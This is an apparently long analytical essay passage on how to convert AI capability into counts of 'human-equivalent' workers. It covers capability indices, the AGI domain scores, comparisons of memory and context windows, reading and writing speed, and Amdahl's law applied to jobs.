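The age range of the models makes the correlations look stronger. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Psychologists would also find a very strong general factor among people if they tested four-year-olds together with adults. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also warns that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing, which would lead to high correlations between them.

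Even so, the common factor is real enough to be useful, and Epoch AI has built a scale on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. It fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

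That month Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The Bayesian method assigns probabilities to the possible values of each AI model's ability, so it can give the probability that one model is more capable than another.

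Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes how the new index handles perfect scores. An S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a statistician has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the scale that such curves use, 99.9% is about 1.5 times as far from the midpoint as 99%, so the choice of replacement can matter for the strongest models, which get perfect scores most often.

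The reason the common factor exists also matters. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once to satisfy customers. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, the ECI could predict performance well only on tasks that developers have worked on.

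### What the models' scale leaves out about people

A factor analysis of models explains how they differ, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them lack. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a test of knowledge and 5, 10 and 15 on a test of learning over several weeks. The scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all of the variance. A person who scores 40 on knowledge and 90 on learning is below the weakest model on the first test and far above the strongest on the second, so no single position on the scale fits both of the person's scores.

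Most people can solve nearly all of the abstract visual puzzles in the original ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. For years many models showed the opposite pattern. The best models have probably passed the average person at such puzzles by now, but they did so by improving in a particular weak area, and their science scores gave little reason to expect that improvement.

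The ECI's units also make it hard to convert into people. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Ratios between scores mean even less. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 is 1.16 times GPT-5's 150, but if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the scores would be 74 and 50, a ratio of 1.48. Calculating how many people one system is worth requires a meaningful ratio.

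Topping the index also does not mean that a model can do a job. The two models that led the ECI in November were among the six mentioned earlier that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The ECI is good for its intended purpose, comparing models with one another over time, but Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its domain.

Some people think that AI progress will soon make the problem disappear. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* objects to drawing people and AI on one line, and cites Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One commenter replied that a newer model, OpenAI's o3, had just managed the task. Another expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, so that a single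 line would describe the trend well enough.

If that happens, AI will dominate people and the order will be beyond dispute, but the count will still depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose the system in the earlier example improves its judgement score from 0.5 to 2 and its learning score from 0.1 to 1.5. It now beats a person in all four domains and counts as 38 people by the arithmetic mean, 11 by the geometric mean, 3.3 by the harmonic mean and 1.5 by the minimum.

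### Ten equal parts of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to score AI against people across many domains. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used psychological account of how human abilities divide up. Each domain is worth up to 10% of the total score, an equal weighting meant to give priority to breadth.

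GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's scores by domain were as follows.

| Domain | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieval from long-term memory | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storage in long-term memory | 0 |

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models would score higher in at least some of these domains. The profile is more informative than the total because it shows a system that writes and calculates as well as an educated adult but cannot retain what it learns from one day to the next.

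Because each domain has a maximum of 10, superhuman ability doesn't raise the score further. This prevents an enormous memory from hiding poor judgement, as it does in the arithmetic mean of uncapped scores. Capped at 1, the savant system's scores would be 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean would be 0.65 instead of 37.7. But a cap assumes that exceeding human level has no value, which is wrong for a system that can read a thousand contracts overnight.

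Below the ceiling, the total is still an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage and suffer from a kind of amnesia. The lowest of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which makes their geometric mean zero too.

An equally weighted total also depends on how ability is divided into domains. Three of the ten domains cover memory, so memory gets 30% of the weight. Counting them as one domain, scored at their average, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 65% without any change to the model. This is the same problem as with Model X and Model Y. The ten domains come from research on how people's abilities vary, so they are a sensible way to divide human ability, but that research gives no reason to think that each domain is a tenth of what a worker needs.

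### Whether people are general

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes people as the standard of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are not general. They say evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects, and that people mistake these for the full range of possible tasks. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and programs that play far better are not especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call the definition unnecessarily narrow, and inconsistent because it uses "general" for a specialised set of abilities.

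Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different sets of problems. Most of the possible problems that people can't solve interest no one. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem rules out an AI system that is best at everything, but not one that is better than people at all the work people do, which is a small and highly unrepresentative set of problems.

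They would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks than how many it can already do. This addresses a weakness of most benchmarks, and it fits the savant system, which scores lowest in learning. But someone would still have to choose which tasks the system should learn and how much each one counts.

Human-equivalent counts do not depend on the claim that people are general, since they compare AI with people only on work that people do. But they have to set the human level at 1 in every domain, and with most averages that choice affects the result. In the example with four domains, the arithmetic mean makes the system worth 37.7 people. If the system's level is set at 1 instead, the person scores 0.01 in short-term memory, 0.02 in reading speed, 2 in judgement and 10 in learning, and the arithmetic mean makes the person worth 3.0 systems. Each then appears better than the other.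 Only the geometric mean gives consistent answers, with the system worth 4.0 people and the person worth 0.25 of a system. That consistency does not mean that any real job combines abilities in this way.

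## Short-term memory far beyond the human range

Language models come closest to a savant profile in memory. Many can take in hundreds of pages at once and reproduce passages from them exactly, yet GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. Schneider's term "savant AI" comes from savant syndrome, a condition in people, but the two are less alike than one might expect from the name.

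### Savant syndrome in people

People with savant syndrome have one or more skills that far exceed their other abilities, along with a developmental disability or a brain injury or disease. Darold Treffert's *Savant Syndrome* (2013) lists the five areas where the skills usually occur: music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial work, and calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any date). Most savants have measured IQs between 50 and 70, though a few score 125 or more. About half are autistic.

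Treffert holds that the skill always comes with an exceptional memory that is very narrow but extremely deep. At 14, Leslie Lemke, a blind pianist with a mental disability, heard Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto once, in a television film, and then played it without a mistake.

Memory is also the most common special skill in data on autistic people in general. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, used parents' reports on 254 autistic people. A skill counted if it was above both the person's general level and the level expected at their age. At least one such skill was reported for 159 people, and 127 of them, about four in five, had a special memory. That is less than Treffert's "always", but the two claims are hard to compare because many of these people would probably not count as savants by Treffert's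 standard, and parents may not list a memory for music separately from musical skill.

Savant skills tend to come with other traits. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, compared 44 autistic adults who reported a savant skill with 36 who did not. The savants described themselves as more sensitive to sights and sounds, more obsessional, and more inclined to look for the rules behind a system. One theory is that obsessiveness drives savants to practise far more than other people, but questionnaires from volunteers cannot establish whether it does. Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka compared 33 autistic savants with 26 other autistic people on a standard intelligence test and found only negligible differences except in digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat back. This difference may mean that savants have a less impaired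 working memory.

Savants differ most clearly from language models in that their memories last. Lemke went on to improvise variations on the pieces he had heard, and later composed his own. Treffert reports that other savants also progressed from copying to creating over many years. A language model loses the contents of its context window when the session ends, and working through one concerto does not prepare it any better for the next.

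A savant's outstanding memory is also usually limited to the area of the skill, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, whereas a context window can hold contracts, recipes and computer code. Savants and language models also have different weaknesses. Treffert attributes many savants' low IQ scores partly to difficulties with language, the area where language models are strongest.

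The closest parallel is savants' recall of meaningless detail, which *Explaining and inducing savant skills* describes as "memory without understanding". A model can likewise hold a text perfectly but fail to use it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, partly because others have long stereotyped them as savants. When applied to an AI system, "savant profile" describes only a pattern of scores and implies nothing about autism.

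### Holding, using and keeping

Repeating a phone number back uses short-term memory. Adding up its digits in your head takes working memory, and recalling the number next month takes long-term memory. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* gives the usual definitions. Short-term memory keeps a limited amount of information readily accessible for a short time. Working memory includes short-term memory and the processes that manipulate what it holds. Long-term memory is a large store that can keep knowledge and past events for long periods.

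Psychologists disagree about how separate short-term and long-term memory are. Some treat short-term memory as its own store, and others treat it as the currently active part of long-term memory. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* reviews this dispute. The two are clearly separate in a language model, which holds the text of the current session in its context window and what it learned in training in its parameters.

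### What people can hold

The best-known estimate of human short-term memory is seven items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reported an experiment by Hayes, who read lists aloud at one item a second and asked people to repeat them. People could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) but only about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Each word carries around ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people would have recalled far fewer than five words. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of "chunks", or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

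People can therefore remember more by learning to build larger chunks. Sidney Smith, another psychologist whose work Miller described, taught himself to convert groups of binary digits into single numbers as he heard them. With groups of three, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0. Smith could remember 12 such numbers, or 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five he reached about 40 digits, more than four times the usual span.

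Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high, because people in such experiments silently rehearse the list and group its items into chunks. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS look like 12 items, but an American reader may need to remember only four sets of initials. Cowan therefore collected experiments that make grouping difficult. In some, the experimenter shows too many items at once to rehearse. In others, people repeat a single word aloud during the presentation, which blocks silent rehearsal. The average limit across these methods was about four chunks, and most estimates were between three and five.

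Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by time and that every task has its own limit. If every task has its own limit, a forecaster has no general human capacity by which to divide an AI system's capacity.

Even with an agreed limit, the ratio between a person and a model would mean little. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 150,000 times the five words that Hayes's subjects could repeat. If memory had scored 150,000 in the earlier example of four equally weighted domains, the arithmetic mean would have made the system worth about 37,500 people. But a lawyer checking a contract has it on the desk and can look up any clause. If the contract counts as part of the lawyer's memory, the lawyer and the model can consult the same text, and the model's advantage is that it can get to each part faster.

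### How a context window works

Before producing each token, a typical model compares its current state with the stored record of every earlier token in its context window. It gives each of them a weight and draws most on those with the largest weights, a process engineers call attention. Nothing in this memory fades with time, so the first sentence of a long document is still available word for word after the model has read the last.

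In people, by contrast, information fades quickly once they stop attending to it. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* lists this fading and limited capacity among five features that all the main theories accept.

Access to the text is uneven, however. The attention weights add up to one, so the longer the text, the more material competes with a relevant sentence for weight. How well the model uses evidence also depends on where it appears in the text and how widely it is scattered. The model keeps nothing when the session ends. The next session starts with an empty window, except for any instructions and saved notes that the surrounding software adds.

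According to *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers were advertising context windows of up to millions of tokens by May 2026. A window of one million tokens holds about 1,500 pages at 500 words a page. The advertised size measures how much text a model accepts, but not how well it can work with that text.

### The gap between holding and using

Early studies of chatbots used the n-back test from psychology. A person taking the test sees a series of items and says whether each matches the one n places before. Cowan had excluded it from his estimates of capacity because it requires people to keep updating their memory as well as hold items in it. Newer tests use long documents and realistic tasks.

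Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on texts ranging from 8,000 to one million tokens. Some tasks required only finding or combining information in the text, while others involved answering questions, understanding code or learning from examples. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the models' overall scores by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 with its reasoning switched off lost 60.5%.

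GPT-5.2's losses were uneven. Its retrieval score, for finding one of eight similar passages, fell from 88 out of 100 to 47, and its score for answering questions fell from 75 to 31. It still scored 98 at learning from labelled examples in the text.

These scores are averages over all lengths up to the limit, so they understate the drop. On texts between 128,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.2 averages about 42 for retrieval and about 25 for answering questions. Part of the drop may come from the size of the context window, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that didn't fit.

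A model's skill at finding passages also poorly predicts its skill at some other uses of the same text. At 128,000 tokens, the correlation between retrieval and understanding code was only 0.07 across the 26 models. Even long-context use is therefore too broad a domain for one score.

Longer documents may contain harder questions. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reduces that problem by giving models the same mathematics problems with and without additional material in the context window. On one set of competition problems, the additional material lowered scores by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average. Filling more of the window can therefore make a model perform worse.

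Long texts can also lead models to give false answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents at lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length, and most models more often invented answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3% of the time at the shorter length and 12% at the longer one. One model did not get worse.

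The losses at any given length are probably smaller in the stronger models released since these tests. But a forecaster scoring memory still needs to know what a model can do with a full window, and can't tell that from the window's size.

### Keeping what was learned

A person who solves a problem at work usually solves it faster the next time. A deployed language model generally keeps the same parameters until its developer releases a new version, so without help it has to solve the problem from the beginning in every session. Developers can train the next version on records of past use, which may improve the model for everyone months later, but this is a poor way to teach a single copy what a particular client said a few days ago.

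The usual remedy is to store information outside the model. Software saves notes or old conversations, searches them when a new session starts, and places the results in the context window. An agent can also write its own notes to a file and read them later. This works well for facts such as a client's billing address, but less well for knowledge that nobody thought to write down. Each step can also fail. The model may leave a fact out of its notes, the search may miss a note, or the model may read the note and not apply it.

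A much larger memory would make the search less of a problem. *MSA* (2026) describes an experimental system that selects which parts of a very large stored text to attend to. On a question-answering test, its score fell by only 8.8% as the stored text grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million, or about 150,000 pages. An ordinary version of the small model it is built on had collapsed by the time the text reached 512,000 tokens. The result is impressive for finding facts, but the test did not measure applying them, which learning a job also requires.

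*CL-bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It gives models new knowledge in the context window and sets tasks that depend on it. Most models solved about 25 to 35% of the tasks when the material was under 4,000 tokens long, and only 5 to 10% when it exceeded 32,000. Length is only part of the reason, because longer material also contains more to learn. More reasoning effort helped, especially with longer material. The low scores on short material are more telling, because 4,000 tokens fit easily into any current window, and the models still failed most of the tasks with the new knowledge available word for word.

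With good notes, a model in late 2026 can pick up where it left off on many tasks. Whether it gets better at a job over months, as a new employee does, depends mostly on how well it can use those notes.

### A worker who forgets every evening

Imagine a lawyer who can recall a thousand pages exactly but forgets everything each evening. To isolate the effect of memory, suppose the lawyer is otherwise ordinary, reading 25 pages an hour and working eight hours a day.

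The first job is to check a 200-page contract for contradictions between any two pages. The forgetful worker reads it once in a day, comparing each page with all the earlier ones. The worker hands in a list of contradictions before going home, so forgetting the contract that night does no harm.

Suppose an ordinary lawyer can keep only 20 pages in mind well enough to notice when a later page contradicts them. To check all 200 pages, the lawyer has to learn the first 20 and read the other 180 against them, then learn the next 20 and read the remaining 160, and so on. The ten passes add up to 200 + 180 + 160 + … + 20 = 1,100 pages, which take 44 hours to read. The forgetful worker needs eight hours, and so replaces 5.5 people.

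This number depends heavily on the 20 pages. If an ordinary lawyer can keep p pages in mind, the worker replaces

(200 ÷ p + 1) ÷ 2

people. That is 10.5 people if p is 10, and three if p is 40. A lawyer with a search tool and a good index would reduce it further.

The calculation also assumes that the worker notices contradictions as reliably as the lawyer. If page 12 requires payment within 30 days and page 180 allows 60, a worker who recalls both pages perfectly still has to notice that they conflict. If the worker missed half of the contradictions, the employer would not know which half, and might have to pay for the other 44 hours anyway.

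The second job is to handle one client full time for six months, or 130 working days. Each day adds ten pages of letters and notes to the client's file. An ordinary employee remembers most of what matters. The forgetful worker has to read the whole file every morning, which takes 24 minutes on the second day, 48 on the third, and the full eight hours by the 21st, leaving no time for the client from then on. Over the six months, the worker does 84 hours of useful work, against 1,040 for the employee, and so counts as 0.08 of a person. Hiring more such workers would not help, because after four weeks all of them would spend the whole day reading.

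A 25-page summary would help a great deal. The worker could read it in an hour each morning and have seven hours left for the client, which would raise the count to 0.875 if the summary included everything that matters. It probably would not, because a remark that seemed trivial in January may turn out to be important in May.

So the same worker replaces 5.5 people in one job and between 0.08 and 0.875 of a person in the other. The average of 5.5 and 0.875 is about 3.2, which is too low for contracts and more than three times too high for clients. A better memory would not change either result, because a worker who could recall 2,000 pages instead of 1,000 would still take a day to read the contract and still run out of time for the client on the 21st day.

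Unlike this worker, a language model can reread a file far faster than a person. After six months the client's file would be 1,300 pages, or about 870,000 tokens, which would fit into a context window of one million. The model could reread it every morning in little time, but at lengths in this range GPT-5.2 averaged 42 out of 100 for finding the right passage.

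## Reading, writing and speed

Language models outpace people by much more in reading than in writing, so a forecaster who gives a model a single speed will overstate how fast it writes or understate how fast it reads.

Speed can mean throughput or serial speed. Throughput is the total amount that all running copies of a system read or write per unit of time. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes steps that must follow one another. If 100 copies each write 50 tokens a second, their throughput is 5,000 tokens a second, but one copy still takes 100 seconds to write a 5,000-token answer. Counts that start from tokens per day measure throughput, but how long a customer on the phone waits for a reply depends on serial speed.

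### Why models read faster than they write

Models read quickly because the whole text exists before they start, so the chip can fetch each group of the model's parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel.

A model writes one token at a time because it uses the text so far to choose the next token. It cannot work out the tenth word of a sentence, for example, until it has chosen the ninth. The chip therefore has to fetch the model's parameters again for every new token.

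Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. A chip that fetches 8 trillion bytes a second needs 12.5 milliseconds to fetch them all, so one session can write at most 80 tokens a second. Arithmetic limits reading speed. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 200 billion FLOP, so a chip that performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s can read 10,000 tokens a second, 125 times as many as one session can write. The advantage shrinks with very long prompts, because the model also has to compare each token with all the earlier ones.

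Engineers can get more writing out of a chip by serving many sessions together, so that each pass through the parameters produces a token for each session, but this usually slows down the individual sessions. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a smaller program predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, much as it would read a prompt. When the predictions are right, the model produces several tokens in little more time than one would take.

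A model's writing speed depends on how many sessions share the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends comparing systems at the same response speed instead of at their peak throughput, since the system with the highest peak may be slow for each user. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* separates writing speed from the time to first token, the delay before an answer begins. That delay includes reading the prompt and any time in a queue.

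### How fast people read, type and speak

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. They read fiction at 260, mainly because its words are shorter. Education Progress notes that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute.

People can take in words much faster when the words are flashed one after another in the same place. In *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate*, Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016) found that readers shown words this way approached 1,200 words a minute when the experiment isolated the decoding of words. They slowed to 800 when there were more words than their short-term memory could hold, so memory, as well as the eyes, limits how fast people read.

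Typing is slower. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, by Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, reports an average of about 52 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers who took an online test. Most people typed 30 to 60 words a minute and a few exceeded 120, according to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*. These are speeds for copying sentences, and people composing their own will usually be slower.

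*No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* gives a range of 140 to 180 words a minute for speech, which is about three times as fast as typing. Listeners can follow recordings well at up to 275 words a minute, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*. This is close to the speed of silent reading, which suggests that understanding may limit the speed of both listening and reading.

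### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares human activities in bits, the unit of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. At that rate, Meister explained to The Transmitter, the typist could type any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. By the same calculation, an average typist produces about 4 bits a second.

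Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks where fingers matter less, which suggests that slow fingers don't explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record-holder took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, and needed slightly longer to make the moves.

The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech in 17 languages. That gap probably comes more from how each calculation treats predictable words than from how fast people talk. The table puts reading at 28 to 45, whereas Brysbaert's 238 words a minute comes to about 20 at one bit per character.

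Some critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, accepts the low figure for conscious tasks but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a brain implant company, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. That calculation treats each posture as independent of the last, although a person's posture largely predicts their posture a tenth of a second later. The objection still matters for human-equivalent counts, because counting nurses or roofers at 10 bits a second would leave out much of their physical skill.

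Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people acting through their ordinary bodies, so it is still unknown whether the brain contains a faster inner stream of plans. Jiang also notes that a short sentence can convey a lot between people who share a history. A manager can tell an experienced employee to "do it the way we did for the Hendersons", but a model may need to read 50 pages of correspondence to understand the same instruction. Some of the model's fast reading therefore only makes up for not knowing what the employee already knows.

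Measuring in bits does not make people and models much easier to compare. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 375 characters, or 375 bits at one bit each, which is 37 times the expert typist's rate. Comparing words gives the same ratio. For reading, the result depends heavily on which human figure is used. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, of which people use only a tiny fraction. A model that reads a million tokens in a minute takes in about 62,500 bits of text a second, so the raw intake of one eye is about 25,000 times higher. A useful comparison would require knowing how much of the text the model uses, which cannot be worked out from the amount it reads.

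### What agents read and write

AI agents read far more than they write. SemiAnalysis collected data on 393 coding sessions from Claude Code users who had agreed to share it. The median request contained 142,016 tokens of input and produced 444 tokens of output, a ratio of about 320 to one. A person would need seven and a half hours to read that input and just over six minutes to type the output. The sample includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, so the ratio is probably lower for short chats.

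Most of the input is earlier text the agent is rereading, and the chips can reuse their earlier calculations for it. If 85% of a median request is earlier text, which is about the share on OpenRouter, the model has to process only 21,300 new tokens. At the round-number speeds above, reading them takes 2.1 seconds and writing 444 tokens takes 5.6 seconds. The agent then spends more time writing than reading, even though its input is 320 times as long as its output.

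### 3,150 readers, 87 typists, no analyst

Suppose someone asks a system to read a million tokens of company records, about 750,000 words, and write a report on whether the company knew its product was dangerous. Assume the system reads all the records in one minute and writes 100 tokens a second. Suppose also that it overlooks the one memo that matters and reaches the wrong conclusion.

| What the forecaster counts | One person | The system | People matched |
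|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 238 words a minute | 750,000 words a minute | about 3,150 |
| Writing | 52 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | about 87 |
| Correct reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three counts describe the same system doing the same job. A person would need more than 52 hours to read the records, so the first count reflects a large saving of time. But the client wanted to know what the company knew, and still has to pay an analyst to find out.

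The first two counts also depend on the choice of human. The system's writing output equals that of 28 people, instead of 87, if the comparison is with someone dictating at 160 words a minute. The counts depend even more on the choice of machine. In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. At 500 words a page, such a system equals about 63 readers or 29 typists.

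Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer. If the system writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, it takes 205 seconds to produce 375 words. That is 110 words a minute, or about the combined speed of two typists. This comparison now understates what the system does, because the typists are copying text and the system is working out what to write.

Speed can sometimes make up for low reliability. If a system solves a kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, and its attempts are independent, then 22 one-minute attempts give it a 90% chance of solving the problem at least once in 22 minutes. This works well for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. With the company records, nobody can tell which of 22 conflicting reports is right without going back to the documents. More attempts also don't help if the system overlooks the same memo every time.

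### An advantage in kind or only in cost

Speed may only make work that people already do cheaper. At $20 an hour, reading the million tokens would cost a little over $1,000 in wages, and an employer in a hurry could divide the pages among many readers. People can also use search engines and indexes to avoid reading most of an archive. On this view, a forecaster should treat the system's 3,150 readers as a lower price for reading.

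If 3,150 people divide the archive and each read for one minute, however, each knows 238 words of it, and none knows whether a letter from March contradicts a memo from October. A single reader who can use the whole text at once can find such conflicts more easily, as with the 200-page contract.

A low enough price can also change which work gets done. The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example from mathematics in *Superintelligence is already here*, an essay reprinted by Asia Times. Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, many of them obscure. Over several months, AI tools helped get about 100 of them marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature for relevant results. Mathematicians could have done this search for any one of these problems, but as the mathematician Terence Tao remarked, people would not go through all 1,000 to pick out the 12 easiest.

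The strongest examples of a difference in kind are tasks with a deadline. Suppose a paramedic needs to know within 30 seconds whether anything in a patient's 300-page record rules out a drug. At the assumed speed, the system reads the record in 12 seconds. Three hundred people reading one page each would need two minutes, plus time to hand out the pages and collect the answers. Spending more on wages cannot achieve the same result if a late answer is worthless and extra people cannot meet the deadline.

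The speed of other work depends on something outside the model. Smith describes a robotic laboratory in which GPT-5 proposed experiments, learned from the results and chose what to try next, cutting the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A commentator he quotes says that a researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while this system tested 6,000 in each round, and estimates that it saved roughly 150 years of laboratory work. At the researcher's pace, one round would take 17 to 25 years, so saving 150 years would take six to nine rounds. More importantly, robots ran the tests, so a person planning experiments for the same robots would also have far exceeded 30 combinations a month. GPT-5 had to wait for each round to finish before it could learn from the results, however fast it reads.

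Some of these delays exist because people built their surroundings for human speeds. Zheng and Meister give the example of roads. Engineers designed junctions for drivers who process about 10 bits a second, and could redesign them for faster machines once people no longer drive. A company could replace a weekly approval meeting with an automatic check, but it could not finish a six-week animal experiment in an afternoon. Speed will therefore become more valuable as people reorganise work around it.

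Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, and their only reason is that computing power keeps doubling. Faster chips let a program finish sooner or try more often, but they don't by themselves correct a program that misunderstands a contract.

### Whether speed and breadth already amount to superintelligence

Smith argues that computers already had superhuman memory and speed of calculation before 2022, but lacked the ability to use language, recognise patterns and reason about concepts. Language models added these abilities at roughly human level. He says the combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be expert in every subject at once and work without rest, which no person can do. He accepts that AI is still worse than people at some things, but says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and nobody concludes from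 this that people lack general intelligence.

The claim about reading is partly right. At a million tokens a minute, a system could read about 750 papers of 5,000 words each in five minutes. That may cover a small specialism, but not a large field, and the text would be several times too long for a context window of a million tokens. The system's breadth of knowledge is more impressive than its reading speed. A physicist who asks whether an idea exists under another name in other disciplines can get an answer that few human colleagues could give.

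One could object that Smith has changed the meaning of "superintelligence". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the word much as Schneider does, for a system that exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains. Smith suspects that AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgement, so the system he describes fits Schneider's category of savant AI better. He could answer that the label matters less than what the system can do, and that people came to dominate other animals without being better than them at everything.

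But an advantage in memory can matter little, since chimpanzees have better working memory than people and still have far less power. Smith's argument depends on his premise that AI reasoning has reached human level, because speed and memory add much more to good reasoning than to bad. The premise looks strong in mathematics, where AI systems have gone well beyond minor Erdős problems since he wrote. It is weaker for work that depends on months of experience with one client or on noticing which memo matters. Smith says it is not yet clear whether AI is supercharging science, since publications have risen sharply but much of the new material seems to be of low quality.

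## From single tasks to whole jobs

A job usually includes many different tasks, but forecasters measure exchange rates on single tasks, mostly ones that a tester can hand over in a file and grade at the end. To turn such a rate into a number of workers, they have to assume that it also holds for untested tasks. If an AI system is slow at some of those or can't do them, a small part of the job can largely determine how many people the system replaces.

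### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. The same arithmetic applies to a job. Suppose the whole job takes one unit of time, and a machine does a fraction f of it s times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The new time is (1 − f) + f ÷ s, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

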